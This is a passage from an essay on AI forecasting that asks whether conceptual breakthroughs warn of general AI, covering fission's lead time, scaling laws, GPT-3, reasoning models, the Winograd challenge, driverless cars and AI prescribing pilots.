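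After that, the world had years of notice. The first paper on fission appeared on 6 January 1939. The review article *Nuclear Fission* (1940) recalls that within weeks many people were sure fission was the most important discovery of the year. According to Badash and colleagues, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb of enormous power had come closer. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, six years and seven months after the first paper. This is the sequence that believers in conceptual signposts expected.

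Fission gave this much notice partly because experiments and calculations could answer the remaining questions, without another discovery as surprising as fission itself. Physicists still made mistakes. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson believed for a while that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out their error. Szilard's calculations in July 1939 then suggested that graphite would work better.

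Openness also helped, though some physicists tried to prevent it. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi describes a private agreement among US physicists to delay publishing their findings. Szilard says the plan collapsed that spring after Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own evidence of neutrons. Once the work did become secret, outsiders could no longer follow it, and most people learned of the project from the headlines about Hiroshima.

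The physicists who recognised fission as a warning sign of nuclear weapons still overestimated how much time they had. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon too distant to examine its implications carefully. They assumed that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation, an estimate that was decades too late.

### When nobody knows how many insights remain

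Fission also looks clearer in hindsight because people now know it was the last big surprise needed. Yudkowsky expected that after each AI breakthrough, people would still not know how many more were needed. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose insights arrive at random, one every five years on average, and engineers need two years after the last one to build general AI.

If everyone knows that exactly three insights are missing, the expected wait is three times five years, plus two, or 17 years. If instead nobody knows the number, and each new insight has a one-in-three chance of being the last, the expected number is still three. The forecast therefore also starts at 17 years, but the two forecasts diverge as insights arrive.

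| Moment | Expected wait if exactly three insights are missing | Expected wait if each has a one-in-three chance of being the last |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first insight | 17 years | 17 years |
| After the first, if more are needed | 12 years | 17 years |
| After the second, if more are needed | 7 years | 17 years |
| After the last | 2 years | 2 years |

When people know how many breakthroughs are needed, each one brings the expected date closer, and the first gives about twelve years' notice on average. But there is about a one-in-eight chance that the other two both arrive within the next three years, which would cut the notice to five years or less.

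When forecasters don't know how many insights are needed, an insight that isn't the last leaves the expected wait at 17 years. The final insight cuts it to two, but only people who recognise it as the last will know this. Anyone who can't tell should weigh a one-in-three chance of two years against a two-in-three chance of 17, which gives an expected wait of 12 years. They would make the same estimate after every breakthrough, including the last.

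A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay describes the same effect with a twenty-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game. That last forecast is badly wrong, but the person made no mistake in reasoning. Likewise, if Wright did say fifty years, his reasoning may have been sound.

In practice people wouldn't know the one-in-three figure, so each insight that didn't produce general AI would give them a reason to think more insights were needed than they had supposed. A series of research successes could therefore lead people to predict a later date for general AI, even though each success was real progress.

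The only dependable notice in this second case is the time it takes to build the system after the last insight. If that took as long as building the atomic bomb did after the discovery of fission, people would have more than six years. The notice would be almost nothing in the case Levin and Maas describe, where one discovery that takes few resources makes existing parts work together. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave a reason to worry about a short interval. If general AI needs several abilities and researchers achieve them one at a time, they will keep improving the early ones while they look for the last. The first complete system could then be far better than people at many things.

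### Misjudging the order as well as the dates

The model assumes that people know how often insights arrive on average. MIRI's 2013 analysis gives reasons to doubt even this. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published a list of 23 unsolved problems. Mathematicians solved some quickly and others only after decades, and some were still open more than a century later. Hilbert also reportedly misjudged the order in which three famous problems would be solved, expecting the Riemann hypothesis to be first. MIRI took that story from a 1980 book by Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham, who wrote only that Hilbert "said something like this" in a lecture in the early 1920s, so his exact words are uncertain.

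The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that its AI model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a result on a related problem. That week Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". On 6 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians saw as a stepping stone to the full one. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis produced with Claude.

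Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, who never expected to see even the October result in his lifetime. He called the November one "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Alpöge and Claude had worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). *Scientific American* had described the state of the problem fairly in August, just over three months before the proof arrived. The October stepping stone did give warning of the proof, but only about six weeks ahead.

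Mathematicians could at least tell when the proof was complete. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two groups of specialists confirmed it the next day. A theory of intelligence would be much harder to check. Researchers might agree that it was elegant and explained much about the brain, but still not know whether it was the last breakthrough they needed until someone built a machine based on it.

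### Two replies to Yudkowsky

Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, disputes the idea that people will stay about equally uncertain until general AI arrives. She expects the evidence to keep changing, so people can choose how much they need before they act. This has happened with other risks. A small group of scientists first worried about damage to the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported them, and restrictions on the chemicals responsible followed. A few researchers' concerns about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, led to a conference at Asilomar, though other scientists objected until the end.

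The die comparison leaves out this kind of evidence, because a partial result in research can show what is still missing, while earlier rolls don't help predict the next one. Warning also improves if progress comes in many small steps. Suppose that 30 known insights remain and arrive every six months on average, instead of three that arrive every five years. The expected wait for the last one is still 15 years, but the standard deviation (roughly how far the actual wait typically is from the average) falls from about 8.7 years to 2.7.

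People could have forecast progress in computer chess this way. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. MIRI reports that only one named the correct year, 1997. Twenty-eight chose a later year, and eleven of those said 2010 or after. Forecasters who extended the trend in the programs' strength came very close. But chess programs had a rating and a fixed target, while researchers had no comparable score for how much of a theory of intelligence they had found. Grace's reply therefore makes a better case for watching measured abilities than for waiting on a conceptual breakthrough.

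In a 2017 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a machine-learning practitioner argued that Yudkowsky had been too quick to dismiss what ordinary researchers could see. Secret work might always be far ahead of published work, but the lack of any sign of it was at least weak evidence that it wasn't. New papers surprised the commenter by how much machines could do about as often as by how little. That balance would have been unlikely if hidden research were far ahead, unless its owners were choosing very carefully what to publish.

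The commenter also believed that general AI would need new theory. Systems were still very poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another, and intelligence seemed to require something closer to concepts and models of the world than to the pattern recognition of neural networks. The commenter couldn't say how long the theory would take, but was confident that general AI would not arrive in five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017. On this view, the lack of a new theory was a reason to think that general AI was not close.

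But the commenter also observed that on the benchmarks where AI was improving, performance had mostly risen in line with processing power, and it was unclear whether newer algorithms had contributed much. If processing power was the main cause, those systems could keep improving without a new theory for as long as somebody paid for more of it.

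## How did AI become general without a theory of intelligence?

Processing power turned out to matter more than new theory, and nobody first had to work out how intelligence works. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI's largest language models grew from about 100 million parameters to 175 billion, while the method stayed much the same. The largest could translate, add numbers and answer trivia questions, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Later training methods made such models much better at mathematics and programming.

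### From predicting text to doing tasks

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The program then calculates the error, called the loss, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token and averaging over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and 1 in 100 gives 4.6. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then moves on to more text.

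This procedure includes no instructions for translation or arithmetic, but the text contains many examples of both. A network can't reliably predict what follows "The French word for cheese is" without some French, or what follows "48 + 76 =" without some way of adding. Memorising a few sums would not help it with new ones. An adjustment that captures a general rule reduces the loss on many passages, so training tends to favour it without anyone choosing the rule or writing it down.

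This explains how a network could acquire skills, but not how a user could get it to use them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) suggested that networks learn to do this from repetition within documents. A web page might list English words beside their French translations, or correct one misspelling after another. A network will predict the later lines better if it can pick up the pattern from the earlier ones. After training on many such pages, it can do the same with a pattern that a user types in. The user gives a few worked examples and leaves the last one unfinished, and the model completes it without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, but leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training.

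### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on scale. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens. When neither the size of the network nor the amount of data held it back, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (K / C)^0.05

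L is the loss, C is the compute used for training, and K is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These gains are small for the compute required, but the trend held steady while compute grew by a factor of about 100 million. Developers could train some cheap models, extend the trend, and estimate how well a much more expensive model would predict text before they paid for it.

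The network's design mattered far less. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, keeping the number of parameters the same, and the loss hardly changed.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find out how developers should divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more data. One of their three methods was to fit this formula:

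L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fit was wrong because the software that searched for the best values had stopped too early.

| Symbol | Meaning | Original value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Predicted loss | | |
| N | Number of parameters | | |
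| D | Number of training tokens | | |
| E | Loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because people can continue a sentence in many ways | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | Size of the penalty for having a limited number of parameters | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks as parameters increase | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | Size of the penalty for training on a limited amount of text | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
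| β | How fast that penalty shrinks as text increases | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Two DeepMind models show how the formula works. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the corrected values, its limited size adds about 0.05 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.13. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, so size and data each add about 0.08, and the total falls from 0.18 to 0.16. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The formula predicts a model's average error but not which abilities the model will have, including emergent abilities that smaller models almost entirely lack.

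Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. The rule of thumb became 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

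Researchers still don't agree on why the scaling laws work. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular suggestion is that the loss follows a power law because language contains power laws, for example in how often different words appear. But it is unclear how well the simplified models behind this idea represent real language. The scaling laws made the next model's loss predictable without explaining what the network was doing.

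### GPT-3 as the turning point

GPT-3 was a large bet that these trends would continue. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had been bad at in-context learning. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if a network stores its skills in its parameters, in-context learning should improve as the network grows. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with an approach they describe as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's.

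Before GPT-3, getting good results on a new language task usually meant collecting thousands of examples and training the model further on them. Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 written instructions and at most a few examples. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, GPT-2 had scored 55. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. On TriviaQA, it answered 64% of questions correctly with no examples and 71% with several, which matched or beat the best systems that also answered without looking anything up. It could add three-digit numbers and use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition once. Larger models also gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

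GPT-3 removed one reason for thinking that general AI must be far away. Earlier in 2020, Etzioni had dismissed victories at games because engineers needed years to adapt each success to the next task. With GPT-3, a user could switch tasks by typing a different request. It was still not general AI. It struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and did poorly on some reading tests.

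### Reasoning and agents

Predicting text is a limited way to learn, because the text contains people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. From 2024 developers relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model produces many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely, so nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like. Models trained this way write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more compute on each question.

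Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared these "reasoning" models with others on four measures of ability. On three, the reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress on it did not speed up. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on abilities that are harder to check either.

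Developers also built agents, which are models that run in a loop with other software. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to test a program. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. This lets a text predictor work on a long task and correct errors along the way. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that hardware capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

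### People who saw it coming

A few people had allowed for this possibility. McCarthy conceded that a learning system might not need a theory, and in 2004 he wrote that approaches that imitate biology, such as neural networks, "should work eventually", though they would have to become more general. He still thought that logic was ahead and that learning to classify things was a very limited kind of learning.

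The idea came up again in December 2011 on the forum LessWrong, where Muehlhauser, under the user name lukeprog, posted part of a chapter he was writing with Anna Salamon. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog, 2011) distinguished "transparent" AI, whose programmers write and largely understand the code, from "opaque" AI, which its creators do not understand. It also stated that nobody knew what groundwork an understanding of general intelligence would need, because nobody knew what it took to build AI. A commenter called lessdazed objected that these were separate questions, since people might create opaque AI first and still not know what groundwork they needed to understand intelligence. The comment anticipated the outcome, but the draft's example of opaque AI was a jumble of modules written by different teams rather than one network trained on text.

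In November 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), gave the name "prosaic" AGI to a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%, and thought it much higher if general AI came soon. He was arguing that the possibility deserved work, which didn't require a high probability. Part of his evidence was that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data had done surprisingly well against methods that required understanding how to think.

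In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a more general method that can use much more computation overtakes it. In chess, Deep Blue relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. Computer vision researchers once programmed machines to look for edges and simple shapes, but now use networks that learn what to look for.

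Sutton thought researchers made the mistake because they planned as if the computing power available to them would stay the same, when it kept getting cheaper. He also thought the contents of minds were too complicated for anyone to write down. He told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, the things McCarthy had wanted to represent in logic. He wanted them to build only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

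Sutton chose his own examples, and they don't show that human ideas are unnecessary. By his own account, modern vision networks still have some built-in assumptions about images, and people had to invent search and learning. But he published the essay more than a year before GPT-3, so he did not fit the pattern to that result.

### What building it would teach

Christiano's conclusion contradicted McCarthy's 1973 case for putting off safety work until people understood intelligence better. If people can build general AI without new ideas about intelligence, that understanding may not come in time. Building such a system would show which methods worked, fill in details of the design, and give researchers something to experiment on. But Christiano thought alignment research was stuck because it lacked proposals definite enough to turn into code, not because it lacked any of these. He expected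 that having the system might make researchers several times more efficient, but would not give them a way to proceed if they had none.

He also estimated a limit on what researchers could gain by waiting to see the final design. In the worst case, each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, but researchers can still prepare for the most likely one. If that design has a 25% chance of being right, knowing the final design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

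*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a 2023 essay, shares his view that AI engineering sheds little light on minds, but is more pessimistic: it argues that anyone who came to understand these networks would see how to make them more capable before seeing how to make them safe. A reader replied that it was odd to think AI had become less of a science once there were working machines to study. The Wright brothers, for example, started with the published data on wings, found much of it wrong, and gathered their own as they improved their gliders.

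The comparison with the Wrights is a good reason to doubt that we would learn as little from prosaic AI as Christiano thought. Researchers can experiment on a trained network, which nobody could have done with McCarthy's unwritten theory. But this understanding would come from studying capable machines, so it would arrive too late to give the warning people had hoped for.

### Did people miss the breakthroughs?

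All of this used ideas that somebody had to discover, so perhaps there were conceptual breakthroughs after all and people failed to recognise them as warnings. The best candidates are backpropagation, the transformer and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, works out how much each parameter contributed to a network's error. Some psychologists treated networks trained this way as models of human thought, so of the three candidates, backpropagation came closest to being received as a theory of the mind. But it only specifies how to reduce an error, not what a network will learn or how large the network must be to learn anything interesting. Eighteen years later, McCarthy denied that bigger neural networks would reach human level. Even someone who took backpropagation as a sign of general AI in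 1986 would have waited 34 years for GPT-3, and could not have known at the start how long the wait would be.

The transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, is a harder case. Earlier networks for language, such as the LSTM, read a text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward, so each step could not start until the one before it had finished. A transformer uses "attention", which lets each position in a text draw information directly from other positions. In training, many processors can therefore share the work of processing all the positions in a passage at once.

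*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) presented the transformer as an advance in translation. According to the abstract, the new design was more accurate, easier to run in parallel and much quicker to train. It beat the best previous result on a standard measure of English-to-German translation by just over one point. In the first peer review on the conference's page for the paper (NIPS, *Attention is All you Need*, 2017), the reviewer called the approach strikingly different and praised it for removing a bottleneck in training. The praise was about efficiency and translation. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight authors, later joked that he might have worried more about the order of the names if he had known how famous the paper would become.

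The paper contained no theory of intelligence for the reviewer to overlook. The transformer's wider importance also depended on how much compute people would later put into it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and kept growing, which nobody had the measurements to see at the time.

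With hindsight, the transformer fits Cremer and Whittlestone's definition of a canary, since so many later advances depended on it. But people could have recognized it as one at the time only if they had known how far it would scale, and Kaplan and colleagues did not publish their scaling measurements until 2020.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the quickest to be taken seriously. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By then anyone could test the new models, so the warning sign was more a measured ability than an idea. The method also spread fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months, using less training compute. This is uncomfortably close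 to Levin and Maas's case in which one last discovery completes the system and needs few resources.

### How much came from ideas and how much from compute

Recent progress in the best language models came mostly from more training compute rather than better algorithms, so people watching for new ideas would have missed most of it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated the separate effects of training compute, release date and developer on performance on a broad knowledge and reasoning test. Ten times the compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, and compute accounted for 80–90% of performance among the best models. The compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared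 across the industry made training only about 7.5 times as efficient.

Technique mattered much more for smaller models. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores, and some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same result. The data end just as reasoning models were becoming common, so the study can't show whether compute has been as dominant since.

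Over a longer period, algorithms look more important. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It attributed about a fifth of the gain to the transformer, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the individual improvements on small models, the combined gain was less than tenfold. They attributed most of the rest to two changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. They estimated that these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

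Both changes save more compute as models get larger, so progress doesn't divide neatly between ideas and compute. Some gains that seem to come from a steady series of new inventions may come from a few old ones that help more as spending rises. The evidence is weak, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that an earlier version of the study extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude of compute.

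Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms comes from better training text, though he admits that he is relying more on experience than on detailed evidence. Developers now filter their data heavily and use other models to write material aimed at the skills they want. Epoch AI finds his argument persuasive. Its best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold, and that better data accounts for much of the decline. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same amount of training compute.

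Epoch AI also observed in February 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. Improvements in data are harder for outsiders to see than a published theory or a larger data centre, because developers rarely disclose what they train on.

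## What became of the named milestones, and which are still missing?

By late 2026 machines had passed most of the tests that involved language, but people had learned surprisingly little about intelligence in the process. Nobody produced the theory of common sense that McCarthy wanted, or the cortical algorithm that Hawkins hoped to find. Most of the progress came from larger networks and more training text. The most important ability still missing is learning from experience after training.

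The Winograd schema challenge has the clearest record of the language tests. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test.

| Milestone | Named by | Status in late 2026 | How machines got there | Warning it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of common-sense reasoning | McCarthy and Hayes, from 1969 | No complete theory | Language models manage without one | None |
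| Taking in a new fact without a redesign | McCarthy, 1998 | Largely reached | Scale | Little, since nobody kept score |
| Winograd schemas | Levesque, 2011 | Reached in 2019 | Scale, plus training on similar questions | A few months |
| Substantial conversation | Etzioni, 2020 | Reached by 2023 | Scale, plus training on people's ratings | Unclear, because people disagreed about what it meant |
| Managing its own thinking | Russell, 2019 | Partly reached | Reinforcement learning | Unclear |
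| Planning over long periods | Russell, 2019 | Reached for much work on a computer | Reinforcement learning and agent software | Gradual, with no clear date |
| Cumulative or continual learning | Russell, 2019; Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021 | Missing | | Still to come |
| Car as good as a human driver | Etzioni, 2020 | Better on average, weak in some rare situations | Engineering and driving data | Years, but only of driverless cars |
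| AI doctor | Etzioni, 2020 | Narrow pilots | Scale, then permission from regulators | Unclear |
| Cortical algorithm | Mountcastle, 1978; Hawkins, 2004 | No agreed account | | None |
| Emulated animals | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Partial models of worms and flies | Better microscopes and AI image analysis | None before AI became capable |

### How the Winograd test fell

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In Levesque's best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Examiners give the machine one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and ask what the pronoun refers to. A simple trick such as choosing the nearest noun works on one sentence and fails on the other, so it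 scores 50% on average. People score about 95%. It seemed that a machine would need some knowledge of things like trophies and suitcases to match them.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues tell the history of the test, which two of them helped build. The 2018 score below comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| Date | System and questions | Score |
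|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entrants in the only formal contest, on 60 related pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | First system to beat chance on the original 285 sentences | 57.1% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 71% |
| May 2019 | Language model with further training, on 273 of the originals | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Larger language model with further training, on the same 273 | 90.1% |

Winograd schemas were one of the two answers Yudkowsky got from his conference panel. Scores were then between 50% and 60%, and the panellist who named the schemas felt quite confident that nobody would reach 80% or 90% within two years, whatever technique they used. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the forecast had about a year left to run, so it expired around the end of 2018.

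The panellist was right, because the best score was still well under 80%. But in June 2019 a team scored 89% on a related version of the test, and by November another had passed 90% on the original questions. Anyone relying on the forecast would have been right for two years and then had less than a year to change their mind.

Each winning system was a network that had learned to predict text and that its developers then trained further on questions of the same type. One group paid online workers to write about 44,000 of these questions. None of the systems contained a theory of how containers work. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, told the test's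 builders that a smart graduate student could probably crack it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

The test also had flaws that nobody noticed at first. Critics found that a machine could answer 37 of the 273 sentences from word associations alone. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A machine can choose the roof simply because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. When a later group corrected for loose scoring, leftover clues and answers that had leaked into the training text, existing models scored significantly lower. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately measure common sense.

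That verdict fits the 2019 systems better than their successors. GPT-3 scored about 88% in 2020 with no special training on such questions, although some of them had appeared in its training data. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder replacements, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task described in words, but chatbots now do both routinely.

### Conversation, planning and memory

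Etzioni's voice-assistant canary was a substantial conversation on a rich topic, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could hold one, in November 2022, less than three years after he proposed it. Etzioni had expected machines to pass the full Turing test only once they reached human level. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and decide which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, but hardly anyone concluded that human-level AI had arrived.

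Russell had asked for systems that really understand language, but no conversation can prove that a system does. McCarthy's test of elaboration tolerance avoids this problem because it only requires a system to cope with a new fact. A user can now add to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that one of the missionaries walks on water, and a language model will usually work out what follows. Earlier models sometimes gave the original puzzle's solution instead, which suggests that this ability grew gradually.

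Language turned out to contain many of the levels of detail that long-term planning requires and that Russell doubted machines could create. Books have chapters, proofs have lemmas (smaller results proved on the way to the main one), and project plans break a goal into steps. A model that has learned from such documents can write an outline, work on one part, check the result and revise the outline, and reinforcement learning makes it better at this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been very hard without some such ability. But nearly all the evidence for this ability comes from mathematics and computer work, whereas Russell's example was driving to work.

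Reasoning models also partly meet another of his requirements, that a system use its computation where it is helpful. They write more intermediate steps for hard questions than for easy ones, though they still write unnecessary steps for some easy ones.

Cumulative learning is still missing. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. It can learn from the text in front of it, as GPT-3 did, and agent software can save notes for it to read later. But after a month of work on a company's accounts, its parameters are no better adapted to those accounts than when it started. Developers can train it again, but that is expensive, and training on new material can damage what a network already knows. On Cremer and Whittlestone's map, continual learning depends on flexible memory. Saved notes are a crude version of that memory, so flexible memory has partly arrived without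 continual learning.

Etzioni's remaining canary, a machine that formulates its own learning problems, is now mostly part of the question of how much AI research can be automated.

### Cars and doctors

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and, under the name Waymo, opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. According to the company's own figures, reported in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers in 270 million driverless miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, also found fewer crashes. It examined about 50 million miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers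 report to police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

To meet Etzioni's canary, though, a car must also cope with rare situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway near San Francisco that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. It had already paused them once that year after similar incidents in May, but its corrections had not solved the problem.

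Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, so they don't contradict the safety figures. A car can have far fewer accidents than people do and still make mistakes that almost no person would. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that remote staff help when the cars have trouble, so the empty driver's seat makes the system look more independent than it is.

The public had plenty of notice that driverless cars were coming, since anyone in Phoenix could watch them improve, but this gave no notice of AI's progress in other areas. Nine days after California took Waymo off its freeways, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Almost everyone who judged by how hard the two tasks are for people would have wrongly expected AI to master freeway driving before it proved the hypothesis.

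Medicine shows another problem with watching what machines do in public. Utah's regulators have let AI take over two small parts of a doctor's job:

- **Renewals.** In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an agent from the company Doctronic may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients.
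- **New prescriptions.** In October 2026 the state allowed a company called Nolla Health to go further, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported. Its software can prescribe for acne, with three stages of physician review.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the second pilot. The patient scans their face with an app and enters a medical history. The software rates the acne from clear to severe, then uses the rating and the history to choose from eight creams and gels. At first, a physician must approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. After 100 patients, the software sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After 500 patients, a physician reviews at least one in ten prescriptions each month.

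This is far short of Etzioni's AI doctor, but the pilot shows what a cautious state will allow. In June 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that their best system had correctly diagnosed about 85% of 304 difficult published cases, while practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet searches, so the comparison favoured the machine. Even so, judging medical AI by the prescriptions it is allowed to write would badly underestimate its ability to diagnose. The head of the American Medical Association told reporters that such tools should not practise alone, and Utah's medical licensing board objected that nobody had consulted it about the renewals. Such objections will affect when the first AI doctor arrives as much as technical advances will.

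### The brain route

Neuroscientists had still not agreed on a cortical algorithm by 2026, or even on whether there is one. Hawkins argued that the cortex constantly predicts what comes next, and predicting the next token proved a powerful way to train a network. But engineers had used word prediction since the early days of information theory, and GPT-3 did not depend on a discovery about the cortex, so the resemblance did not serve as a warning.

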